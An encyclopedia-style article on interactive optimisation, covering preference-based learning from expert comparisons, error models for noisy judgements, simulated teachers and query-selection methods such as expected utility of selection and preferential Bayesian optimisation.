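# Learning from expert feedback in interactive optimisation

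## Improving a result that only a person can judge

Interactive optimisation is a method for improving a design, a setting or a program when no formula can score the results and a person has to judge them. A computer system proposes candidates, the person judges them, and the system uses the judgements to propose better ones until the person is satisfied or wants to stop. People have applied it to coffee blends, computer graphics, hearing aids and the control of robots. Researchers call the person the expert, which implies that she knows what she wants, though she may still misjudge a candidate.

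### The loop, with coffee and with a robot

*Machine learning and the expert in the loop* (Sebag, 2014) introduces the subject with the usual small example, blending coffee. A recipe gives the percentage of each bean, such as 33% arabica and 25% robusta. In an ordinary optimisation problem, a function F would score any recipe, and the computer would search for the recipe with the highest score. Nobody can write down F for taste, but a taster can drink two cups and name the better one, so her judgement takes the place of F.

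Suppose the system proposes that recipe and a second one, with 43% arabica and only 15% robusta, and the taster prefers the second. The system then raises its estimates for recipes similar to the second and lowers them for recipes similar to the first. The size of these changes depends on its response model, an assumption about how likely each answer is given what the taster really likes. Next, the system could propose a blend with even less robusta, which would probably please her, or one with a bean she has not yet tasted, which might taste bad or might be far better than anything so far. Specialists call the first choice exploitation and the second exploration, and every such system has to balance the two.

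Each recipe is a candidate, or possible solution. The cup is the demonstration, which is what the expert sees or tastes of a candidate. The system assumes that her answers reflect a utility function, a hidden score for how much she values each demonstration. She never states this score and may not be able to.

The candidate and its demonstration differ more for a robot than for coffee. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) tested such a loop on a single robot in a maze and on two interacting robots. The candidate is a policy, a rule that determines which action the robot takes in each state (its situation at a given moment). Running the policy once produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, which the expert judges without having to read the program. The steps are the same as for coffee: the robot demonstrates a policy,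 the expert ranks it against others, a learning program estimates from her rankings how good a policy is, and the robot uses the estimate to build new policies.

Let x be a program and Φ(x) the behaviour that one run of it produces. Chance affects each run, so the program's worth is the average utility of its runs, E[U(Φ(x))]. Judging behaviour while searching among programs has the drawback that a small change to x can produce a very different Φ(x). Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) pointed this out in *Programming by Feedback*, the paper that joined the parts of the loop into one algorithm. A small change to a recipe usually gives a similar drink, but a small change to a robot's program may send the robot into a wall.

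### Where a fixed objective goes wrong

The usual way to train a policy is reinforcement learning, which begins with a reward: a number that a designer attaches to each state. The computer then looks for the policy with the highest expected total,

E[r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + …],

where r(s₀) is the reward of the first state, r(s₁) that of the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward is one kind of fixed objective, a formula or program, set before the search begins, that scores every candidate.

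Even coffee blending sometimes has a fixed objective. In April 2023 the German science news service idw carried a press release on software that finds new blends of raw beans to match a taste the roaster already sells. The software can measure how close a blend comes to that taste, but a roaster who wants something new and better has no such target.

People can often recognise a good result long before they can specify or make it. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001), a survey of about 250 papers, describes a test with lighting in computer graphics. Subjects had to give the image of a woman a certain mood by adjusting the position and intensity of three lights. Researchers compared lighting set by hand with lighting that a system developed from the subjects' judgements. The system gave experienced designers no significant benefit, since they knew what they intended and got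 there quickly by hand, but it helped people with little or no experience. The benefit seems to depend on people being better at judging a result than at making one.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) observed in *APRIL* that even an expert can hardly design a reward for a swarm of robots or demonstrate the behaviour she wants, but can often still rank what the robots do.

Other objectives are easy to list but hard to weigh against one another. A reward for medical treatment, for example, has to assign a number to a patient's death. Akrour and colleagues, following earlier work by Fürnkranz and others, called any such number fairly arbitrary and noted that a designer can hardly learn how it affects the treatment policy except by trial and error. In *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, Akrour (2024) cited a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare for the similar point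 that the weights trading a drug's efficacy against its toxicity depend on personal experience, which varies between people. If so, more careful tuning will not produce weights that are right for everybody.

Akrour also warned that slight changes to a reward can change behaviour greatly. Suppose a driving program gains 10 points for the time it saves by overtaking a lorry, but loses c points if it crashes, which happens once in a thousand attempts. Staying behind the lorry scores zero. Overtaking is then worth 10 − 0.001c on average, so the best policy is to overtake when c is below 10,000 and stay behind when it is above. Raising c from 9,900 to 10,100, a change of 2%, therefore changes the best policy, while raising it from 2,000 to 9,000 does not. An optimiser picks whatever scores highest, however small the margin, so behaviour changes abruptly at thresholds that the designer cannot see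 in advance.

Rewards also have to come often enough for the system to learn from them. Sebag gave the example of a robot that gets a reward only when it reaches a treasure. The robot wanders and learns nothing until it finds the treasure by luck. Designers can add smaller rewards along the way, but then they have more numbers to tune.

Fixed objectives can still suit tasks with a clear reward, and Akrour credited reinforcement learning with notable successes in games. For other tasks, he argued, the designer already has a behaviour in mind and searches for the numbers that would produce it. She watches what the system does, changes a weight and tries again. This already puts a person in the loop, but clumsily, because she has to turn her judgement of the behaviour into numbers. In *Learning with the human in the loop*, Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer (2015) gave another reason to keep a person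 involved: the world may change after someone has written the specification.

### Breeding candidates by eye

The oldest large family of such systems is interactive evolutionary computation. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores each with a fitness function, and makes the next generation by combining and randomly altering the better ones. In the interactive version, a person replaces the fitness function. Takagi traced these systems to the biologist Richard Dawkins's 1986 biomorphs, which are branching figures whose "genes" set the number and angles of their branches. Dawkins picked the figures he liked, the program mutated them, and insect-like shapes emerged after repeated rounds. In the mid-1990s, Herdy used a similar method to develop coffee blends, with tasters making the selections.

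In some versions the user rates every candidate, while in others she only chooses which ones to keep, as a breeder would. SBART, a program for making abstract images, displays twenty pictures at a time; the user selects the ones she prefers, and the program breeds twenty more from the equations that produced them. The case for a human judge is stronger for hearing aids, because only the wearer knows how the device sounds. Takagi (2002), in the Japanese version of *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, reported that users rated aids fitted this way higher for speech, speech in noise and music than aids fitted by a conventional method of compensating for hearing loss.

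The search is easier than it looks because a person cannot tell very similar results apart, so it only has to reach any result in the best area, not an exact point. Evolutionary search also copes with inconsistent judgements. Takagi cited simulations, based on measured fluctuations in people's ratings, in which the fluctuations had little effect.

The weakness of this method is that users get tired. A screen holds only so many images, and sounds or films are harder to judge because the user has to remember earlier ones while attending to the next. Takagi put the usual limit at 10 or 20 generations, or 200 to 400 images at twenty per generation. That is a lot for a person to judge but very few for an evolutionary algorithm, which could continue past that number if it used a computed fitness function.

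Researchers first tried to reduce the effort of judging. In GenJam, which evolves jazz melodies, the listener presses a "good" or a "bad" button while the music plays. In *Human-Adaptive Robot Interaction Using Interactive EC with Human-Machine Hybrid Evaluation*, Suga, Ogata and Sugano (2008) had the user judge a few representative candidates and let the system estimate the rest. In a later talk, Takagi favoured comparisons between pairs, which he said tire the user less and reach a good result sooner.

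Another remedy is to get more out of each answer by fitting a model of the expert's utility function, so that the system can use all her earlier answers each time it makes a proposal. A plain evolutionary search uses each judgement only once, to select the next parents. Brochu and colleagues fitted such a model in 2007 for computer-generated images, and Akrour and colleagues believed this was the first system of its kind. Takagi had defended treating the person as a black box, on the ground that nobody can model a personal preference perfectly. That objection still stands, but a rough model can be enough to find a good candidate.

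Fatigue can make a user's answers inconsistent as well as cut a session short. Akrour and colleagues noted that all the proposals may look equally poor at the start, and that towards the end they are all so good that the user easily misranks them. In both phases she sees little benefit from her effort, becomes inconsistent, and gets worse proposals as a result. Newer techniques have not removed the problem. Akrour wrote in 2024 that comparison methods built on deep neural networks need 500 answers or more, which he called unrealistic and orders of magnitude more than older methods with well-chosen questions need.

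### What each kind of feedback demands

Choosing the better of two cups asks about as little of an expert as possible. Akrour and colleagues ranked the alternative forms of feedback by the expertise they require, and Sebag (2015), in *Programmation*, listed what the system has to do for itself with each one. The system has to do more when less is asked of the expert.

| The expert gives | She must be able to | The system must |
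|---|---|---|
| A reward for every state | Put a number on any situation that may arise | Compute the best policy for those numbers |
| A performance of the task | Do the task well herself | Copy the performance, or work out the aim behind it |
| A correction | Improve on what the system did | Infer her utility function and find a candidate that does well by it |
| A comparison | Recognise the better of two demonstrations | Infer her utility function, explore, and choose which demonstrations are worth showing |

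Most authors call the second kind of feedback "learning from demonstration". The expert provides the demonstrations, whereas in interactive optimisation the system does. Copying her actions works poorly in situations that her demonstrations did not cover. The alternative is to infer a reward from the demonstrations and then train on it, but Akrour cautioned that this inference can be ill-conditioned, meaning that the data do not determine a single answer. He also thought that neither approach left much room for solutions the expert had not considered. Such methods suit tasks that people already know how to do, and he gave helicopter aerobatics as an example.

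Correcting the system's attempt requires less of the expert than producing a solution from scratch, but she still has to know which changes would improve it. She also takes over the exploration. A system that only makes small changes to its best candidate can get stuck on a mediocre one that is better than all similar candidates, and the expert can free it by moving it to a different part of the search space.

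When the expert only compares results, the system has to do the exploring, and each answer gives it very little information, only which of two results she prefers. The table ranks types of feedback by the knowledge they require and doesn't account for the effort involved. An expert needs no engineering knowledge to compare long robot runs, but she does need patience, and Akrour and colleagues acknowledged that long demonstrations make ranking errors more likely. Short clips are easier for her to compare, but to use them well, the system needs someone to specify beforehand which starting situations are worth showing. The table has no separate place for human reward signals, which are scores a person gives while watching a system act.

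### Finding the best without ranking the rest

The number of comparisons stays manageable because the system does not need to learn everything the expert likes and dislikes. Akrour and colleagues distinguished active ranking, where the goal is to learn the whole preference function, from interactive optimisation, where the goal is only to find its highest point.

Finding the best blend takes far fewer comparisons than ranking them all. Even with a taster who never errs, ranking 16 blends takes at least 45 comparisons in the worst case, because there are 16! possible orders (about 2 × 10¹³) and each answer to "which of these two is better?" can at best halve the number that remain. With the same taster, a knockout tournament finds the best blend in 15 comparisons, because each one eliminates a blend. For a thousand blends, a full ranking takes at least about 8,530 comparisons in the worst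 case, and a tournament takes 999.

Nobody will drink 999 pairs of coffees either. Because similar recipes tend to taste alike, the system can learn something about many blends from one answer, and it has to exploit this. Sebag compared the task to twenty questions, in which twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one word among 2²⁰, about a million. That figure assumes that every question halves the remaining possibilities and every answer is correct. A comparison of two coffees seldom divides the possibilities so evenly, and tasters make mistakes.

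A system that stops once it has found the best candidate learns almost nothing about how the taster would rank the blends it passed over. If her liking later shifts towards one of them, her earlier answers will be of little help.

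## Inferring preferences from comparisons that are sometimes wrong

A taster who says she prefers the second cup may have misjudged it. If the system treated her answers as certain, one mistake could rule out the blend she likes best, and no utility function would fit two contradictory answers. A response model avoids both problems by giving every answer some probability of being wrong.

### Three models of error

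Let z be the preference margin between demonstrations a and b, which is the difference in utility U(a) − U(b). Akrour named the Bradley-Terry or logistic model as the most common choice:

P(she prefers a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βz)).

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) called β the rationality constant in *B-Pref*. When β is zero, the expert answers at random, and as β grows, her probability of naming the better demonstration approaches 1. With β = 1, she answers correctly with probability 0.55 at a margin of 0.2, 0.73 at a margin of 1 and 0.95 at a margin of 3.

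Thurstone's model of 1927, also called the probit model, starts from how an error might arise. The expert perceives each utility with a random error that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and she names whichever demonstration seems better at that moment. The difference between two such errors has standard deviation √2σ, so

P(she prefers a) = Φ(z / (√2σ)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The logistic model follows from the same story if the errors have a Gumbel distribution instead, as Benavoli (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, noted.

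In the simpler constant-error model, the expert names the better demonstration with probability 1 − ε, whatever the margin. The table compares the probabilities of a correct answer, with σ set so that the probit and logistic models agree at a margin of 1.

| Margin | Logistic, β = 1 | Probit | Constant error, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
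| 6 | 0.998 | 0.9999 | 0.90 |

The logistic and probit models predict that most errors occur in hard comparisons, where the two cups are almost equally good. The models differ little until the comparison is very easy. At a margin of 6, the logistic model predicts about one error in 400 answers and the probit model about one in 9,000, so a single mistake on an easy pair distorts the probit model's estimates more. The constant-error model suits an expert who sometimes presses the wrong button, but it is implausible for two nearly identical coffees, because nobody can tell them apart nine times out of ten.

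Real experts probably make both kinds of error, and some systems combine the two models. Christiano and colleagues combined them in an influential 2017 system that learned from comparisons of short clips. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) described the constant part of that system's error model as a 10% rate of wrong labels. Lee and colleagues, following the same 2017 work, used training targets of 0.95 and 0.05, which imply a wrong answer only 5% of the time. *Programming by Feedback* uses another compromise, called ridge noise, in which errors stop above a certain margin.

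### Updating after each answer

The system starts with a prior, its probabilities over possible utility functions before any answers. Bayes' rule turns these into the posterior, the probabilities after the answers so far:

P(U | answers) ∝ P(U) × P(answer 1 | U) × P(answer 2 | U) × …

Suppose only two hypotheses are possible and they are equally likely: the margin between blends a and b is either +1 or −1. The taster prefers a. Under the logistic model this answer has probability 0.73 if the margin is +1 and 0.27 if it is −1, so the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.73. If she prefers a again, and the second answer is independent of the first, the probability becomes

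0.73² / (0.73² + 0.27²) ≈ 0.88.

Had she preferred b the second time, the two answers would have cancelled out and left the system at 0.5.

Smaller margins make answers far less informative. With margins of +1 and −1, three agreeing answers raise the probability of the favoured hypothesis to 0.95. With margins of +0.2 and −0.2, the expert has to name one blend 15 more times than the other to reach the same probability.

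A real system updates many utility functions at once in this way, and each of them scores every blend.

### What comparisons leave open

Adding 5 to every utility leaves the differences between them unchanged, so it does not change the taster's answers. Comparisons therefore cannot identify the zero point of utility, and a system may find her favourite blend without learning whether she would willingly drink it.

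The data also can't determine the scale of the utilities unless the noise level is known. If every utility doubles and β halves, the logistic model gives the same probabilities. A taster with strong preferences and a poor palate would answer just like one with mild preferences and a fine palate. Designers usually fix the scale by setting β or σ to 1, which expresses utility in units of the expert's own error. The resulting utilities can't be used to judge whether one expert cares more than another.

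We can recover even less under the constant-error model, because only the expert's ranking of the demonstrations affects the answers. This matters when chance affects each run. Suppose one program always makes a robot walk slowly, while another makes it walk fast nine times out of ten and fall over one time in ten. The expert prefers fast walking to slow walking and slow walking to a fall. This ranking does not determine which program has the higher average utility, because that depends on how much worse a fall is.

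The logistic and probit models can recover how much the utilities of two runs differ, as well as which is higher, because the expert confuses the runs more often when their utilities are close. But the estimate is only as good as the assumed curve relating errors to utility differences, and it is weakest when the difference is large. If the expert never mistakes a fall for a success, her answers show that the difference is large but reveal little about how large. The penalty for a crash, which was hard to choose for the driving program, is therefore also hard to infer from comparisons of single runs.

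### Weighted sums and Gaussian processes

A system also needs some assumption about the form of the utility function, or an answer about one pair would tell it nothing about other candidates. The simplest form is a weighted sum of features,

U(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …,

where each φ is a measurable property, such as the percentage of a bean, and the system has to infer the weights w. In the earlier coffee example, the preferred recipe had ten percentage points more arabica and ten fewer of robusta. Her answer suggests that arabica deserves a higher weight than robusta. It gives no hint of how either compares with the other beans, whose total share did not change. For that, the system needs a query that replaces some arabica with another bean.

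Weighted sums have few unknowns, so they need few answers, but they can be badly wrong. If the features are the percentages of each bean, a pure coffee made from the bean with the largest weight always scores highest, even if the expert prefers a blend. The designer can add features such as squares or products of percentages, but has to guess which ones matter.

Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, avoided choosing a formula. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and the usual version assumes only that similar candidates have similar utilities. Before any answers, the utilities of any set of candidates follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero and covariance

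K(x, x′) = exp(−(κ/2) × squared distance between x and x′).

The setting κ determines how quickly the similarity fades with distance. If two blends lie 10 units apart and κ = 0.01, the correlation between their utilities is 0.61, so an answer about one blend reveals a good deal about the other. Raising κ to 0.1 reduces the correlation to below 0.01, so the same answer reveals almost nothing about the other blend.

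Chu and Ghahramani combined this prior with the probit model. Their algorithm finds the most probable utilities given the answers, a problem with no false peaks to get stuck on, and then approximates the posterior by a normal distribution around them. For a new pair r and s it predicts

P(she prefers r) = Φ((μᵣ − μₛ) / √(2σ² + v)),

where μᵣ and μₛ are the estimated utilities and v is the system's remaining uncertainty about their difference. Early in a session v is large, so the predictions stay near 50% even for an expert who rarely errs.

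Chu and Ghahramani set κ and σ to the values that gave the observed answers the highest overall probability, but a short session may not contain enough information to determine them. A surprising answer may mean that the taster's liking changes sharply between similar blends, which calls for a larger κ, or that she made a mistake, which calls for a larger σ. A dozen answers will often fit both explanations.

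Their experiments suggest that too many settings can make predictions worse when there are few comparisons. One version gave each input its own κ so that the algorithm could learn which inputs mattered. On a dataset with 13 inputs and 700 training comparisons, this reduced wrong predictions from 12.9% to 10.4%. On a dataset with 27 inputs and only 100 comparisons, it increased them from 14.4% to 16.6%, though these results varied by about two percentage points between random selections. In both datasets, the comparisons came from recorded numbers. An interactive system would usually have fewer answers, and more of them would be wrong.

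Dewancker, Bauer and McCourt (2018), in *Sequential Preference-Based Optimization*, took a more cautious approach for problems such as tuning a driverless car for comfort. They put a prior on the settings that control similarity and averaged over plausible values when choosing the next candidate. This keeps settings that happen to fit the first few answers from having too much influence on the search, but it makes the results depend more on the designer's prior. They tested the method on mathematical functions with simulated answers, so it is unclear how well the prior would suit a real passenger.

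Weighted sums and this kind of Gaussian process assume that one utility function can rank all the candidates. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* drops that assumption to allow for cyclic preferences.

### When the assumed error rate is wrong

Suppose an expert errs on 20% of comparisons, but the system assumes 2%. If either candidate in a pair is equally likely to be better, then after two agreeing answers the system calculates about a one in 2,400 chance that they are wrong, when the real chance is one in 17. It may therefore discard the better candidate and not return to it. If its utility function is flexible, it may also fit sharp changes in her preferences to answers that were only mistakes.

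Overestimating the error rate wastes her time instead. If she errs on 2% of comparisons but the system assumes 20%, it needs five agreeing answers to reach 99.9% certainty, when two would be enough. This matters a lot because she may give only a few dozen answers before she gets tired.

With the logistic model, a wrong β can be harmless, because the system may learn utilities on a different scale without changing the ranking. It becomes a problem when a prior or a cap limits the size of the utilities, because their scale can then no longer adjust to compensate.

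Another approach is to correct the training loss, the penalty that a learning program tries to reduce. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes such a correction for language models trained directly on comparisons. If a person says that a is better than b, and a known fraction ε of answers are reversed, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε) L(a over b) − ε L(b over a)] / (1 − 2ε),

where L is the ordinary loss for the stated order. Averaged over random reversals, this equals the loss on error-free answers. At ε = 0.5 the denominator is zero and nothing can be learned. The guide puts most real annotation between 5% and 20%.

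Overestimating the expert's error rate, ε, has a different effect here than in the Bayesian example. If the true rate is 10% and the program assumes 20%, the average corrected loss is about 1.17 times the loss for the right order minus 0.17 times the loss for the wrong order. The loss for the wrong order has no upper limit, so the program can keep lowering this average by exaggerating the margin, which makes it overconfident.

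Some losses can be used without knowing the error rate, ε. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) treats comparisons as a classification problem with some wrong labels. If the losses for the two possible orders always add up to the same constant, random reversals multiply the difference between the two losses by 1 − 2ε. This does not change which order is best if ε is below one half. However, such a loss recovers only the order of two demonstrations, not the size of the margin. The argument also assumes that errors are equally common for every pair.

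### Testing with simulated experts

The effect of errors is difficult to measure with real people because nobody knows their true utility functions. For *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues replaced the expert with programs, called teachers, that compared short segments of robot behaviour using a known reward. The Oracle teacher answered perfectly, and each of the others departed from perfect answers in one way.

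| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the segment with the higher total reward |
| Stoc | Follows the logistic model with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Matches Oracle but reverses 10% of its answers |
| Skip | Gives no answer when both segments are poor |
| Equal | Reports a tie when the totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives later steps more weight, with a factor of 0.9 per step |

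Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal but often poorly with Mistake and Stoc. On the hardest walking task, Skip and Equal were more useful than Oracle, so an expert who may decline to choose between similar segments is not necessarily a worse teacher.

They also tried label smoothing, which trains the model to predict 0.95 instead of 1 for the preferred segment. It helped very little on a walking task with the Mistake teacher. A target of 0.95 corresponds to a 5% error rate, half the true rate, so a correction that better matched the true rate might still help more.

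The simulated teachers are easier to interpret individually than to compare with people. Reward scales differ between tasks, so a teacher with β = 1 can make many errors in one task and few in another. Akrour also cautioned that little is known about how well simulated users match real ones.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Many later methods try to detect wrong answers. *RIME* (2024) introduced one that checks each answer against the current reward model, a function trained to score behaviour. It keeps answers that fit the model's predictions and can reverse those that strongly contradict them. This works best when errors are random, because the correct answers then train the model well enough to identify the wrong ones.

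In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested preference-based reinforcement learning with random errors and with errors concentrated in particular kinds of comparison. They trained simulated robots with 10% to 40% of the answers reversed. On a running task with 30% errors, the average score was 473 when the errors were random and 182 when they affected the pairs to which the reward model gave the most similar scores. With 40% errors, the scores were 309 and 2 respectively. Errors on such pairs are hard to detect because the model does not firmly predict either answer.

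The pattern differed on a walking task with 30% errors, where the robot scored higher with errors on close pairs than with random ones, 498 against 363. The test was also harsher than ordinary indecision, because the simulated teacher reversed every answer below a threshold, whereas a person who can't tell two runs apart should still be right about half the time. Even so, error detection was not a safe default, since on the running task RIME failed to come first in 94% of the comparisons with three methods that didn't try to find errors.

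Mistaken comparisons do less damage when the options are nearly identical. Li and colleagues used an image-reading AI model as the teacher in a task where a cart balances a pole. The teacher gave the wrong answer 46% of the time, but the trained system scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the same proportion of errors was random. Most of the teacher's mistakes concerned nearly identical images, so the reward model still learned to tell good positions from bad ones. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the harm errors do. Metz and colleagues simulated similar errors by adding noise to the reward before comparing segments, which mostly reverses the preference between segments with similar rewards.

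Human answers can differ from a programmed reward even more than these simulations suggest. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human comparisons of a robot hand manipulating a pen contradicted the task's reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in another. The paper treats these contradictions as noise, but guessing would produce a rate of about 50%. Some of the people may therefore have been judging by something the reward left out, which would make the reward a poor standard for deciding who was wrong.

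Large numbers of answers can overcome errors that are independent. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 answers, more than any single expert will give, and used the Bradley-Terry model to reverse 33.6% of them. Performance improved with more data in much the same way as without errors, although the theory predicts this only for larger numbers of comparisons.

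More answers also help less if the system does not pool them. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2025), in *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons*, studied a method that makes a small random change to the current candidate, asks which version is better, moves accordingly and then discards the answer. Their guarantee improves with more rounds only up to a point, because its noise terms do not shrink. A larger change makes the comparison easier but gives a cruder indication of where to move. The limit on improvement applies to what they proved, and in their simulations the method still approached the best setting of a simple controller.

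### Judging the judge

The most direct way to estimate a rater's error rate is to include questions with known answers. Questions of taste have no known answers, but repeating them can help. If the rater errs independently with probability ε each time, she gives the same answer twice with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². Agreement on 82% of repeated questions therefore suggests an error rate of 10%, assuming she does better than chance.

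With three or more raters, their agreement with one another can replace the known answers. Suppose three people answer the same questions and err independently. Raters 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, raters 1 and 3 agree 66%, and raters 2 and 3 agree 62%. Let c be twice the agreement rate minus one, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If r₁ is twice the first rater's accuracy minus one, then

r₁² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃ = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64,

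so r₁ is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the other two. The system can then weight their answers. A 90% rater multiplies the odds in favour of her choice by 9, while two 70% raters who agree multiply them by only about 5.4, so she outweighs both of them together.

This calculation assumes that the same answer is right for every rater. If one rater likes bitter coffee and the others don't, it treats her taste as unreliability. Interactive optimisation often serves a single person, such as a hearing aid wearer, and other people's opinions are a poor measure of that person's errors. The system can instead estimate σ or β from the person's own answers, though this has the difficulties already described for short sessions.

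Asking the expert to repeat a comparison helps if her errors are independent. With an error rate of 20%, the majority of three answers is wrong 10.4% of the time and the majority of five 5.8%. Close pairs need far more answers. At a margin of 0.2 under the logistic model, she would have to answer about 270 times before the majority was right with probability 0.95. Choosing the worse candidate in such a pair does little harm, since the two are almost equally good.

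Asking the expert the same question again does not correct an error that she makes every time. The Myopic teacher in *B-Pref* gives little weight to the start of a segment, so it would give the same wrong answer a hundred times. Li and colleagues gave the example of a football that is barely visible in the image, which a person may overlook on every viewing. The expert may also remember her first answer and repeat it. If she consistently misreads one pair in ten, any number of unanimous answers about a pair still leaves a 10% chance of error.

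A different question is more useful in such cases. The system can show the expert a new run of the same program, film it from another angle, or ask her to compare each candidate with a third. She is then less likely to make the same error each time, though a habit such as ignoring the start of every run would still affect all her answers.

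## Choosing which candidates to show next

An interactive system has only a few dozen answers to work with, so it has to choose its questions well. It could show the two candidates with the highest estimated utility, or the two whose comparison would reveal most about the expert's preferences, but either rule can waste a question.

### The two favourites can make a poor pair

Suppose the system has narrowed the taster's preferences down to three utility functions, all equally likely. They give four coffee blends these scores:

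| Blend | First function | Second function | Third function | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| b | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 |
| c | 6 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| d | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Blends c and d have the best averages, but c beats d under all three functions. If the system shows these two, the taster will certainly choose c, which is worth 7 on average, and the system will learn nothing. If it shows a and c instead, she will choose a under the first function and c under the other two. Her choice is then worth 10, 6 or 9, which averages 8.33. Blend a's poor average does her little harm because she can always choose c.

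Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, called this average the expected utility of selection, or EUS. For a query q, the set of candidates shown,

EUS(q) = Σ P(she chooses x) × E[U(x) | she chooses x],

where the sum runs over every x in q. In later work, Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, pointed out that showing the candidates with the highest averages would be the right policy for a user who chose at random.

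EUS measures how good the shown candidates are for the expert. To measure how good they are as a question, the system can use the expected posterior utility, or EPU. This is the average utility of the best recommendation it could make after hearing her answer:

EPU(q) = Σ P(she chooses x) × max over all y of E[U(y) | she chooses x].

The only difference is that EPU lets the system recommend any candidate after the answer, including one it did not show. EPU is therefore never lower than EUS. For the four blends, if the taster makes no mistakes and guesses when two blends are tied, the values are:

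| Pair shown | EUS | EPU |
|---|---|---|
| c and d | 7 | 7 |
| a and b | 6.67 | 7 |
| a and d | 6.67 | 8.33 |
| a and c | 8.33 | 8.33 |

Replacing a with b in the last two rows gives the same values. Comparing a and d is as informative as comparing a and c, because the system learns from either answer whether the first function is right, but the taster gets a worse cup from a and d.

### Why a good selection is also a good question

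The pair with the highest EUS in the table also has the highest EPU. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that this always holds for an expert who makes no errors. Their proof starts from any query and replaces each candidate with the one the system would recommend if the expert chose it. With a and d, the system would recommend a if she chose a and c if she chose d, so the new query is a and c. She can pick whichever candidate in the new query she likes best, which is at least as good for her as the recommendation that followed from her old answer. The EUS of the new query is therefore at least the EPU of the old one, and no query can have an EPU above the highest achievable EUS.

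This matters because EPU is slow to compute. For each possible query and each possible answer, the system has to update its posterior and search all the candidates for the best recommendation. EUS does not need that search. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) reports that exact optimisation over 506 products took two weeks with EPU and two days with EUS. A greedy method, which adds one product at a time to the set, took 0.93 seconds. Repeating the replacement step from the proof until the set stopped changing took 0.05 seconds, but this can end with a set that is not the best.

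The equivalence still holds with a constant error rate if the system may show fewer candidates than the maximum. With logistic errors it holds only approximately, but Viappiani and Boutilier showed that the loss is small. For two candidates it is at most 0.279/β, where β is the expert's rationality constant. An expert comparing two candidates that differed by this amount would name the better one only 57% of the time. The loss is small because most of her errors affect close pairs, where choosing the worse candidate makes little difference. It is largest when the two differ by about 1.28/β, where she is wrong 22% of the time.

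Viappiani and Boutilier concluded that there is no trade-off between exploration and exploitation, which is surprising because that trade-off is usually central. Their conclusion depends on two assumptions. First, they measure a query's value only one answer ahead, so a query gets no credit for leading to a better second question. Second, they assume that the expert benefits from the candidate she chooses and loses nothing by seeing the others. That is reasonable for a shopper looking at a list of cars, but less so for a patient who has to walk in two exoskeletons.

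### Preferential Bayesian optimisation

The percentages in a coffee recipe can vary continuously, so a system cannot list every pair of blends. Bayesian optimisation handles this with two components, which *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes for laboratory experiments. A surrogate model, usually a Gaussian process, estimates each candidate's value and the uncertainty of that estimate. An acquisition function then scores how useful each candidate would be to try next.

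Preferential Bayesian optimisation learns from an expert's comparisons between pairs of candidates. The system starts with a few random pairs and fits a Gaussian process to the expert's answers. It then shows the pair with the highest acquisition score, adds the new answer to the data and refits the model. When the expert stops, it recommends the candidate that the model estimates to be best.

The 2007 system for computer graphics mentioned earlier worked this way. Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, in *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data*, built it to help digital artists choose the settings of a simulated material, and used expected improvement as the acquisition function. Dewancker and colleagues later used the same rule in their software. If a candidate has estimated utility μ and standard deviation s, and the current favourite has utility f, its expected improvement is

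EI = dΦ(d/s) + sφ(d/s), with d = μ − f,

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the area to its left. Suppose the favourite has utility 5. A similar blend with an estimate of 5.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3 has an expected improvement of 0.25. An unfamiliar blend with an estimate of only 4 but a standard deviation of 3 has an expected improvement of 0.76, so the system shows the unfamiliar one. It will probably be worse, but it could be much better.

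Brochu and colleagues tested the tool with people who had to find a given target image by repeatedly picking the image most like it. Over 50 searches with each method, users needed 8.6 rounds on average with expected improvement, 17.9 when the system showed the images it was most uncertain about, and 18.4 with random images. The uncertainty method, which tries to learn the whole utility function, was hardly better than choosing at random. Because the users had a target in front of them, the test measured how efficiently the tool searched but not whether it could follow a vaguer or changing taste.

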